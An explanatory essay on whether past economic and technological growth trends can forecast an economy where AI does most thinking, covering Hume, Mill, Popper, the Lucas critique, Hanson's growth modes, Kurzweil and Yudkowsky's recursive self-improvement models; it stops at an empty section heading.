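# Can past social and economic trends forecast a world where AI does much of the thinking?

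## Trends, laws and the conditions for carrying a pattern forward

Most long-range forecasts, which try to describe an economy or society decades from now, start from past records of things like output, wages, population and election results. Artificial intelligence (AI) creates a special difficulty for this method because people did all the thinking behind those records, when they made discoveries, ran firms, bargained over wages and voted. Forecasters now use these records to predict societies in which AI systems do much of the mental work, and they disagree about how far the records still apply.

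*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical report on how fast a self-improving AI might advance, describes world economic output over recent decades as growing at a roughly steady percentage rate. Citing the economist Robin Hanson, it puts the doubling time at about fifteen years, or growth of some 4.7 percent a year. If that rate held for another 150 years, output would double ten times and reach about a thousand times its present level. The doubtful step is assuming that output will keep doubling every fifteen years because it has until now. Throughout that period, inventors all had much the same brain, around 1,250 cubic centimetres in volume and wired in much the same way. We can't tell from the past doubling time what would happen if machines took over the inventing. Output might keep doubling every fifteen years because something other than minds sets the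 pace, it might double much faster, or the old pattern might break down altogether.

### Three uses of the past

A forecaster can extend a curve, compare the new case with similar old ones, or estimate how causes relate to effects and predict what would happen if the causes changed. People often switch between these methods within a single argument, though the methods rely on very different assumptions.

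Extending a curve means continuing a trend, a regular change in a measured quantity over time, beyond the existing data. This requires no theory of why the quantity changes, but it does require choosing the curve's shape. In exponential growth, the percentage growth rate is constant, so the doubling time is too. A quantity growing at 1 percent a year doubles about every 70 years. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the quantity's size. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and its annual growth rate in percent always equals its size, so that it grows at 1 percent a year when its size is 1, 2 percent when it is 2, and 4 percent when it is 4. Its size after t years is then 100/(100 − t). The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5, and in year 100 the formula reaches infinity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic curve must fail before that date.

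| Year | Exponential growth at 1% a year | Hyperbolic growth starting at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4.00 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |

After twenty years the two curves differ by only about 2 percent, too little to tell them apart if the data are slightly noisy. By year 90, one forecast is four times the other.

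The outside view is a forecast based on how similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. Yudkowsky takes the term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. If a family finished its Christmas shopping on 21, 23 and 22 December in the last three years, the outside view for this year is 22 December. The inside view works from the details of the case at hand. The family lists the presents, the shops and the free Saturdays, and concludes that it will finish on the 12th. In the experiments that Yudkowsky summarises, people who planned in more detail gave more optimistic and less accurate dates. This year's shopping is very like last year's, but it is much less obvious which past cases belong in the reference class for an economy run largely by machines.

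Estimating a relation is the most ambitious of these uses, because it can yield a number for a situation that has never occurred. Say that records show households spending 90 cents of every extra dollar they earn. A government plans to send each household $1,000, and the forecaster predicts $900 of new spending. For this to work, the relation between extra income and spending must be invariant, meaning that it stays the same when other conditions change. If households treat a one-off cheque differently from a rise in salary and save most of it, the forecast fails even though every past figure was correct. Economists call it a structural break when a relation that fitted earlier data stops holding.

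### Hume, Mill and Popper on regularities in history

Philosophers asked what justifies projecting a social pattern into the future long before economists did, and an early answer was that people do not change. In section VIII of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume wrote that human nature "remains still the same, in its principles and operations", and that the same motives always produce the same actions. He argued that we can therefore understand the Greeks and Romans by studying the French and the English. He compared wars, intrigues and revolutions to a scientist's experiments, and thought the chief use of history was to discover constant principles of human nature from them. He also thought this uniformity was strong enough to test witnesses by. If a traveller described a people without avarice, ambition or revenge, his listeners would know he was lying as surely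 as if he had described centaurs and dragons.

Hume accepted that manners differ between ages and countries, because custom and education mould the mind from infancy. He thought the way motives and circumstances act on a person stays constant. Examples of strange customs therefore don't count against his view, but he could reason from London to Rome only because both cities were full of people. The traveller's story might be true if his far country were full of machines, since an AI system need not have avarice or a desire for revenge.

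John Stuart Mill thought that a pattern's constancy was not enough to justify extending it far into the future. In book VI, chapter X of *A System of Logic*, he discussed French writers of his day who hoped to find a law of progress in history and use it to predict what came next, as a mathematician can work out an algebraic series from its first few terms. Mill agreed that history has regularities, but he denied that an order of succession among states of society, however uniform, could ever be a law of nature. He considered it only an "empirical law", a summary of what had happened so far. He argued that societies change because circumstances and people act on each other, so any regularity in the sequence must follow from the laws of the mind and of the formation of character. Until someone had connected it with those laws, Mill wrote, nobody could rely on it "beyond, at most, strictly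 adjacent cases".

Mill did not believe that anyone could deduce history from human nature alone. Every generation is influenced by all the earlier ones, so the chain of causes is far too long to compute, and a slight error at one step would grow at each later step. He therefore proposed to look for regularities in history and then check whether human nature made them likely, or at least possible. He thought this check indispensable because few nations had reached a high stage of development, and fewer still had done so independently. Misreading one or two of them could easily produce a wrong law.

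Under Mill's rule, the bare record of the fifteen-year doubling supports a forecast for the near future, under conditions much like the present. If an economist can derive the doubling time from the way people save, study and invent, the forecast extends further, but only to times and places where people still do these things, and not to a world where AI does them instead.

A century later Popper (1957), in *The Poverty of Historicism*, attacked the belief that history follows laws of development and that whoever discovers them can predict its course. He called this belief historicism. He argued that a law holds universally, whereas the evolution of human society is a single process that has happened once. A statement that population grew for several centuries describes only those centuries. Trends exist, in his view, but a trend persists only while certain conditions persist, and historicists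 overlook those conditions. Christian Perone's 2017 blog post, *The same old historicism, now on AI*, made the same criticism of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's exponential laws. The criticism does not apply to a forecaster who names the conditions and says what would end the trend, and Popper did not object to conditional predictions.

Popper's other argument concerns knowledge. A writer for Mises Wire, an online magazine, reduces it to three steps: the growth of human knowledge influences the course of history; no rational method can predict the future growth of knowledge; therefore nobody can predict the future course of history. Most of the difficulty is in the second step, which is persuasive about the content of future knowledge but much less so about its pace. Anyone who could state in full what physicists will discover in forty years would already have made the discovery. But Gordon Moore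 observed that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles at regular intervals, and by Yudkowsky's account this still held several decades later, in 2013, although nobody at the start knew which inventions would keep it going. So it is sometimes possible to predict the rate of discovery without predicting any particular discovery. However, the engineers were human throughout that period, and Popper's argument gives no basis for predicting what happens to the rate when AI does the engineering.

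### Lucas and the Phillips curve

Economists encountered this problem in practice and described it mathematically. In 1958 A. W. Phillips published a study showing that, from 1861 to 1957, wages in the United Kingdom tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Other economists found similar patterns with price inflation and concluded that a government could have less unemployment if it accepted more inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that this trade-off would not last. In the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

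Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained in 1976 how a curve could fit the past well and still be useless as a menu. In his model a producer sees the price of her own goods rise but cannot tell at once whether other prices are rising too. If only hers has gone up, it pays to produce more. If all prices have gone up, she gains nothing. She has to guess, and past experience tells her what share of a surprise to treat as a change in her favour. Averaged over all producers, and with prices that drift upwards at a steady average rate, this gives:

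output = normal output + θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Here β measures how strongly producers respond to a better relative price, and θ is the share of a price surprise that they interpret as a change in relative prices. Lucas derived θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level. When the general price level becomes more erratic, θ falls because producers learn to attribute more of any surprise to inflation.

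Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1 and the two variances are equal, so θ is 0.5, and that everyone expects the usual 2 percent inflation. A year of 4 percent inflation then raises output 1 percent above normal, and a year of zero inflation lowers it 1 percent below. An economist who plots these years finds a straight line, with each extra point of inflation raising output by half a percent. She predicts that steady 6 percent inflation will keep output 2 percent above normal permanently. But when the government tries this, people come to expect 6 percent, the gap between actual and expected inflation closes, and output returns to normal. If the new policy also triples the variance of the general price level, θ falls to 0.25, and an inflation surprise has half its former effect on output.

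The economist had good data and a good fit. Her line described people with one set of expectations, and the policy gave them another. This is the Lucas critique: a pattern that held under one set of conditions may fail when those conditions change, because the behaviour behind it changes. Lucas stated it for economic models in general. Such a model has the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for outside influences such as government policy, ε is chance, and θ now covers all the fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule that policy follows. A new rule brings new values of θ, and a simulation that keeps the old ones gives the wrong answer.

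Lucas's critique implies that a forecast may be badly wrong, but not in which direction. The error was an overestimate for the Phillips curve, but it can also be an underestimate. Lucas also examined Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson's forecast of how an investment tax credit would affect firms' demand for equipment. Their method treated the credit as permanent, but firms that know it comes and goes have a reason to buy while it lasts. For a credit that is usually off for five years and then on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the standard method would give, and in an extreme case about seven times as large. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would shrink these ratios somewhat.

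Lucas largely exempted short-term forecasting from his critique. He observed that if forecasters believed the parameters θ were fixed, they would want as many years of data as they could get. Instead, they ignored figures from before 1947, refitted their equations often and adjusted them whenever recent errors ran in one direction. They behaved as though θ drifted, which is why their forecasts for the next few quarters were good. This comes close to Mill's allowance for adjacent cases. But short-term forecasts can still fail when a government announces a temporary tax surcharge, because households adjust their spending at once and the old equation is wrong from the first quarter.

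Historical evidence on the Lucas critique is mixed. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used annual figures for the United Kingdom from 1857 to 1987 and for the United States from 1892 to 1987. Consistent with the critique, they found sizeable shifts in the wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two main shifts coincided with the abandonment of the gold standard in 1914 and the breakdown of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in the late 1960s. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Olivier Blanchard found that the sharp change in American monetary policy of October 1979 had little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but did shift the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Judging whether a given relation will break, and how soon, therefore requires evidence about that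 relation.

### When the kind of mind never varies

Lucas proposed that economists build their models on things that a change of policy doesn't affect, mostly people's tastes and the available technology. He expected β to be fairly stable over time and between countries at a similar level of development, because it reflects how easily goods can be stored and how willing people are to work more now and less later. Hume would have recognised the reliance on people's willingness, since the producers in Lucas's model revise their expectations but keep human wants and ways of reasoning. A change in who does the producing could alter both the tastes and the technology on which Lucas wanted to base his models.

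A simple notation makes the difficulty exact. Write

y = f(x, h)

where y is the outcome of interest, such as output or wages, x stands for the measured inputs, such as machines, land and the number of workers, and h stands for the kind of mind at work. In every historical observation h has the same value, "human".

Suppose, for simplicity, that the true relation is y = (a + ch)x, and that h = 1 for humans. In the records, y is always half of x, which tells us that a + c = 0.5 but not what a and c are separately. Perhaps a is 0.5 and c is zero, in which case the kind of mind makes no difference, but a could also be zero and c 0.5, or a could be 0.8 and c −0.3. All three pairs fit the whole of history perfectly, but for a machine mind with h = 2 and an input of x = 10, they predict outcomes of 5, 10 and 2. Another thousand years of human data would let us estimate a + c more precisely but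 would leave c exactly as uncertain as before.

The problem affects both sides of the dispute equally. Anyone who expects the old trend to continue under machine thinking assumes that c is about zero, while anyone who expects a great acceleration assumes that it is large and positive. Yudkowsky invoked the Lucas critique in favour of the acceleration, but the critique implies only that the curve may break, and he needed further arguments to show that it would break upwards. Those arguments have to come from outside the historical curve, whether from theory, experiments with AI systems, or a part of the record where h did vary.

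Also, h may not have been constant. Mill, unlike Hume, stressed that the qualities of most people differ from one age to the next. Literacy, schooling and computers have changed what a person can do with the same 1,250 cubic centimetres of brain. The record has no useful variation in h if h means the design of the brain, but plenty if it means what a trained and equipped person can accomplish. In the second case, a forecaster can estimate the effect of h, at least within the range that history covers. Some relations barely involve h, such as the time concrete takes to set, which is the same whether the foreman is a human or a machine.

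A forecast therefore depends heavily on which features of AI systems the forecaster puts under h and which under x. The number of workers has varied enormously in the past, so economists can study its effects. An economist who treats AI systems as additional workers, cheap and quick to copy, has in effect moved them from h to x, and can then use relations estimated on human data. That is reasonable if only the amount and quality of the work matter to the relation, but much riskier if it also depends on workers eating, voting, saving for old age or wanting a raise.

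## The case that growth patterns outlast changes in what drives them

Robin Hanson projects the pattern of past breaks in the growth rate, so his method does not require any economic relation to survive the arrival of machine thinking. He accepts that the growth rate changes when an economy changes deeply enough, as it did when our ancestors went from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, and he asks how large those changes were. If the jumps resembled one another, a forecaster can estimate the next one without knowing how AI systems will think. The Lucas critique therefore has less force against this method than against extending an ordinary growth curve.

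### Two million years of output

Hanson (1998) set out the argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he kept revising until December 2000. The figures below come from the May 2000 revision. He began with estimates of world product, the market value of everything people produce, at 54 dates going back to two million BC. Nobody recorded output for nearly all of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population, because income per person long stayed close to subsistence. Until the last century or two, the series is therefore mostly an estimate of population. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's population figures with newer ones, based partly on genetics, which put about ten thousand people on Earth two million years ago.

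Hanson's term for a long period of steady growth is a growth mode. His first model simply adds four of them together:

world product = A × 2^(t/230,000) + B × 2^(t/860) + C × 2^(t/58) + D × 2^(t/15)

Here t is time in years, and A to D set the initial size of each term. A fast term can start too small to make a visible difference for thousands of years, then overtake the others within a few of its own doublings. Hanson chose the numbers that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of world product. The average error was 1.8 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004.

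He could not say what the term with the 58-year doubling time stood for. It seemed to be there only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a plain sum allows. He therefore replaced the plus sign with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, which economists use for inputs that can partly stand in for each other:

combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x is the output of the old growth mode and y is the output of the new one. If a is 1, this is the sum of the two. If a is very large, output equals whichever mode is bigger, and the growth rate switches all at once. If a is close to zero, the switch is very slow. The overall growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, with a weight of y^a/(x^a + y^a) on the new mode. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. With those values, the weight on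 farming rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three farming doublings. The weight on industry takes about 430 years to rise as much, or nearly seventy industrial doublings. He thought the difference made sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry gave farmers better technology.

| Fit | Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of world product |
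|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times | 8.7 |
| Sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | about 270 times | 7.5 |
| Sum | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | about 15 times | 3.2 |
| Sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4 times | over 6.3 |
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| CES | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
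| CES | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times | over 9.2 |

Hanson preferred the CES fit, which gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years. The world economy was doubling only about every 15 years because, according to that fit, the transition to industry was only half complete in 2020. The speed-up for hunting is measured relative to the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years.

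Hanson's simplest explanation for jumps in growth is that a faster mode is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The new mode would then begin in a small sector and grow there at its own rate. He found a possible example in scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. He suggested, "only weakly", that what was fundamentally new about industry was the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists.

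### From past jumps to the next one

The extrapolation assumes that the next jump will be like the earlier ones. Each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than its predecessor, so the doubling time would fall from fifteen years to about eight weeks. Output would then grow about a hundredfold in a year. Hanson's own figures of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks are shorter because he started from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which he divided by each of the three CES speed-ups.

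In May 2000, Hanson wrote that if the model was sound and the next jump resembled the old ones, it was "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change would probably come within a century. He was more cautious in the December version, Hanson (2000), whose abstract says the record "weakly suggests" that a growth mode with a doubling time measured in days might appear in that period.

Hanson took the argument further in a June 2008 blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*. He counted perhaps four earlier transitions: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He expected the next to take a few years at most. He also used these cases to forecast inequality. The first to adopt a new mode of growth seemed to gain less of an advantage each time, partly, he thought, because people had become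 better at sharing information and more dependent on one another. Britain, for example, started the industrial revolution but did not pull far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. He therefore doubted that one AI system in a basement could take over the world.

IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which Hanson wrote for the engineering magazine in the same month, explains why machine labour is a plausible cause of the next jump. Farming, mining, energy and transport each account for only a few percent of activity in rich countries, so even a great improvement in one of them would do little for the whole economy. But about two-thirds of income in those countries goes directly to wages. Hanson argued that if machines could do most mental work as well as people, even without being cleverer, growth would accelerate for three reasons. Firms could make workers much faster than families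 can raise and educate them. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. And a larger computer industry would improve computers sooner.

Ten years earlier, Hanson had been more doubtful about sudden change. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) modelled growth as the outcome of supply and demand for investment, and put the switch to fast growth about 150 years away. A new technology could bring the switch forward only by greatly raising the return on investment, and he doubted that any single technology could do so quickly. Someone who forwarded Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* to a mailing list in 2004 asked how he reconciled the two positions. The 2008 article contains a possible answer. Almost every investment project uses labour, so cheap machine labour could raise returns on nearly all of them at once.

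### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil also believes that a pattern of growth continues when what drives it changes, but his pattern is one accelerating curve without jumps. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technology, like biological evolution, speeds up because it uses the products of each stage to create the next. Any particular technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. A different technology then takes over and follows its own S-curve. Together, these curves form an exponential that continues after each one levels off.

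His main evidence was the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which used five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, but thought three-dimensional chips would keep speed per dollar growing.

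Kurzweil supported this with a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount spent on computing. He assumed that

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂NV

so that dW/dt = c₁c₂NW. If spending is constant, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, so does the percentage growth rate of knowledge, and the result is what Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. (The solution printed in his essay has an algebraic slip, but the equations do lead to this result.) The curve he fitted to the machines is

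calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900 and just over one year in 2000. Extending this trend, Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is critical of him, he has also repeatedly said that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it.

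These equations have no term for human engineers. Knowledge grows in proportion to the amount of computing, whoever does the designing. People did the designing during the twentieth century, so the constant c₂ must include what they contributed, and Kurzweil assumed that it would stay the same when machines took over. He thought people could not keep up the pace without machine intelligence. But he also wrote that a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, could make one year like a millennium. If so, c₂ should rise sharply when machines take over, and a curve fitted to human engineering would be too low.

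The computer scientist Jaron Lanier also questioned the data, asking whether Kurzweil was choosing points that fitted the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half An Argument* that the trends become clearer as he adds points, and that no calculating device of 1901 could match the price-performance of those of 2001. His reply is good evidence that computing got cheaper, but weaker evidence for the shape of the curve. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* offers better support, from a separate historical database covering storage, bandwidth and calculation, each measured by performance and by cost. It used only the points that set a record in their time, which is reasonable for tracking the best available machine but means the series can never show a decline.

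Even a perfect forecast of computing progress would not predict economic growth. In 2005 the economics website Econlib proposed testing Kurzweil's expectations for the economy by whether output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level. That would have required growth of about 8.4 percent a year, and no large rich country came close. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* returned to these hopes more than halfway to 2040 and asked readers whether any of them felt true. Computing became vastly cheaper over those years but did not make the rest of the economy grow at anything like the same rate.

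### How much a few jumps can support

Hanson's pattern rests on very few cases. The CES fit contains two jumps between modes of human economic growth, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, with speed-ups of about 250 and 140 times. If speed-ups, measured on a logarithmic scale, are draws from a single bell curve, these two observations give a standard 95 percent prediction interval for the next jump that runs from no speed-up to a factor of nearly 40,000. Most of the pattern's apparent precision comes from adding a third case, the step from animal brains to human hunters, which narrows the interval to between about 50 and 650 times. That would mean a doubling time between half a week and seven weeks.

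The transition to humans is the only one in which the kind of mind changed, so it matters more than any other for a forecast about AI. But Hanson tracked the size of the largest brain before it, and the number of people and what they produced after it. He acknowledged that brain growth "isn't directly comparable" because it is not obviously growth in world product. A speed-up of 150 times between two different quantities is weak evidence about how much one economy will accelerate. The farming and industrial transitions compare similar quantities, but people did the thinking both before and after them.

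The forecast also depends on the choice of formula. The plain sum has the same number of free parameters as the CES model and fits nearly as well, with a modestly larger squared error. But it splits the rise of industry into two smaller jumps, and if the next jump could resemble any of the four in that fit, the new doubling time might be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. With a four-year doubling time, the economy would grow by about 19 percent a year, which is extraordinary but far slower than doubling every fortnight. Hanson's published ranges changed accordingly. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list in June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, in a copy posted in 2006, gave seven to sixteen days, and the 2008 magazine article gave a week to a month. The article based its range on speed-ups of 60 to 250 times in an economy that doubles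 every 15 years, but that calculation gives three weeks to three months. Reaching about a week requires the faster underlying rate of the CES fit.

The timing is even less certain. Hanson's sample dates for the next transition ranged from 1963 to 2162, depending on the fit and on which quantity he assumed to be similar across growth modes. He tested the models by refitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the following century. The sum model predicted a 35-fold increase, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it placed the midpoint of the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020, although it got the underlying doubling time almost exactly right. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. But industry was already well under way by 1900, so the models were predicting the rest of a transition in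 progress, while the AI forecast concerns one that has not begun.

A harder test of Hanson's method is to apply it as someone in 1700 might have, using his figures for the earlier modes. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two speed-ups then available gives an industrial doubling time of about four or six years. The CES estimate is 6.3 years and the plain record shows 15, so a forecast that would have sounded mad in 1700 comes within a factor of four. This is the best evidence for the method, and it fits Hanson's remark that correct predictions of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. However, the method would have missed the date by a wide margin. If farming had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting did, industry would not have taken over until after AD 3200.

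Another objection is that Hanson picked his transitions after seeing how things turned out. He does have a rule: a transition counts only if it changes the overall growth rate, which excludes even fire, writing and computers. But the rule doesn't settle how far back to go or what to measure there, and in the magazine article he counted between three and five eras, the fifth being the growth of the universe before animals. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called the wider problem "reference class tennis", since someone else could group the same forecast with failed prophecies of a new world. Hanson replied that his case had never rested on this projection alone, and that the real issue was how well grounded each side's abstractions were.

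Recent growth is a particular problem for the CES fit. With Hanson's parameters, the world economy's doubling time should have fallen from about 19 years in 1950 to about 14 in 2003, as the weight on industry rose, and it should be about 12 now. Yet his own magazine article describes growth between 1950 and 2003 as relatively steady, with little sign of acceleration. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth in the last half-century fell well behind the long-term trend, though it concludes that the longer record still leaves room for radical increases. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, argues that about 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another rise in the growth rate. That argument leaves a jump possible but doesn't support the model that produced the two-week figure.

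In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson also looked for tests in the distant past. He reasoned that if the shift to farming was as smooth as the shift to industry, growth should have accelerated gradually from about 100,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. As support, he cited new finds, including stone-tipped spears much older than archaeologists had expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of far later sites. These finds do count against a sudden revolution, but they would fit a smoothly accelerating curve with no separate modes as well as they fit his model.

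One reader of that post complained that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because most people would have forgotten it by the time anyone could check it. The prediction would also be hard to check early. In Hanson's own simulation, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6 percent of its previous level, say from 5 percent to 5.3. The year before, the effect is less than a tenth as large. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040. If he is right about the shape of the jump, ordinary growth figures will give almost no sign that it is coming until a year or two before.

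## The case that past trends hold only while humans do the thinking

Hanson treats the arrival of machine minds as one more jump in a series. Yudkowsky thinks the earlier jumps are a poor guide to this one. People reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in many things, but they could never use them to get larger brains, faster neurons or a better design of mind. An AI system could make such improvements to itself, so he expects it to grow far faster than any trend in the human record.

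The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a still better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the idea in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, arguing that progress would become much faster once greater-than-human minds were driving it. However, Good's argument doesn't establish how quickly machines would improve. The better machine might take a day or a century to design, and each improvement might be larger or smaller than the last.

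### Moore's law as a record of engineers at work

Yudkowsky recounts questioning Ray Kurzweil in person in 2001 about a chart on which a $1,000 computer became as powerful as a human brain, then a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times, all on the same Moore's law curve. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a curve produced by human engineers into a period with minds a billion times as powerful as their own. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the curve going. He then seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky adds that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his position since.

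Kurzweil assumed that the machines would fit the curve, whereas Yudkowsky tries to explain the curve by the work of engineers. He supposes that each generation of chips requires a certain amount of new knowledge and better manufacturing tools, which engineers produce by thinking, experimenting and building. On this view, Moore's law reflects how quickly people with ordinary brains did this work, and faster engineers should make the same progress in less time.

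A critic might object that nobody has measured this "difficulty", whereas anyone can count transistors. Yudkowsky answers with an extreme case. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and pass signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thinks it is physically possible to build a mind that runs a million times faster than ours. It would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and about 2,400 years' thinking in 21 hours. If chips still took 18 months to double, these minds would do 1.5 million years of thinking per doubling. That makes it hard to believe that the rate of progress depends only on calendar time. We can't infer from the example how much faster chips would improve, because even very fast minds would have to wait for factories.

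### Researchers who run on their own chips

Suppose that human researchers, thinking at a constant speed, double the speed of computers every 18 months. Now let the researchers themselves run on those computers. The first doubling still takes 18 months. The second also takes 18 months of thinking, but the researchers now think twice as fast and finish it in 9. The third takes 4.5 months, and so on:

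18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Here the researchers wait for a full doubling before they move to faster machines. If they benefit from each small improvement at once, the process is quicker. Let t be the time on the calendar in months and y the months of thinking that the researchers have done. Computers then run at 2^(y/18) times their original speed, and so do the researchers, which gives

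dy/dt = 2^(y/18)

The solution is

speed = 1/(1 − t/T), where T = 18/ln 2, or about 26 months

The first doubling takes 13 months and the second 6.5, and the formula's hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in month 26. Yudkowsky does not believe the 26-month figure, and he expects physical limits to stop any such curve. He predicts only that Moore's law would run much faster if the researchers worked much faster.

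Both versions assume that every doubling needs the same amount of thinking. Suppose instead that each one needs r times as much as the last. The researchers double their speed at each step, so doubling number n, counting the first as zero, takes

18 × (r/2)^n months

When r is less than 2, each doubling is shorter than the last, and together they take 36/(2 − r) months. When r is exactly 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed and every doubling takes 18 months, as Kurzweil suggested. When r is above 2, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

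| Months taken by | r = 1 | r = 1.14 | r = 2 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Second | 9 | 10.3 | 18 | 22.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 5.8 | 18 | 28.1 |
| Fourth | 2.3 | 3.3 | 18 | 35.2 |
| Fifth | 1.1 | 1.9 | 18 | 43.9 |
| All doublings, without end | 36 | 42 | no limit | no limit |

The infinite totals matter less than they seem to. Even if physics allowed only ten more doublings, they would take under three and a half years with r at 1.14, compared with 15 years at the old pace.

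### How much harder chips became

We can estimate r from research on computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If density doubled every two years until the mid-2010s, it doubled about 22 times. Spreading an 18-fold rise evenly over those doublings gives an r of 18^(1/22), or about 1.14. The total is then about 42 months, or 56 if the first doubling takes two years instead of 18 months.

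This makes it hard to accept Kurzweil's suggestion as a description of the past. With r at 2, keeping up the pace for 22 doublings would have required about four million times as much research effort. An industry that began with a thousand researchers would have ended with four billion. Carl Shulman similarly observed that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

Yudkowsky argued that if difficulty had risen smoothly and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers would have made much slower progress than they did. The estimate of r supports him, but it also means that researchers "of constant speed" could not have sustained Moore's law by themselves. The trend lasted because firms kept hiring more of them. With a fixed number of people, each doubling would have taken 14 percent longer than the last, and a single doubling would now take more than 30 years.

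Some economists dislike the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short note from an American economics think tank, points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling was a vastly larger step than the first. It argues that needing 25 times as many researchers for such a step is unsurprising. The objection to the wording is fair, but it doesn't affect the calculation, in which doubling chip speed doubles the researchers' speed whatever the starting point. The note's own figures, a 25-fold rise in researchers over 25 doublings, also put r at about 1.14.

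Nintil, a blog, describes the method as working out what it costs to keep progress going, and reports that a follow-up study found the same pattern outside the United States. But rising costs could mean either that problems got harder or that firms got worse at research. If part of the extra effort was wasted, the true r is below 1.14 and the case for acceleration is stronger. If the count missed research by suppliers or universities that grew faster than the rest, r is higher, but only an enormous omission would bring it near 2.

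The future is less certain, because r could rise as transistors approach the size of atoms. Yudkowsky thinks it would be an odd coincidence if chips became much harder to improve just as AI systems took over the research, and that the systems would still gain from whatever improvement remained. But the timing may be less odd than he thinks, because if running an AI researcher takes very advanced chips, AI researchers will arrive only after the easier improvements to chips have been made.

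### Factories, money and experiments

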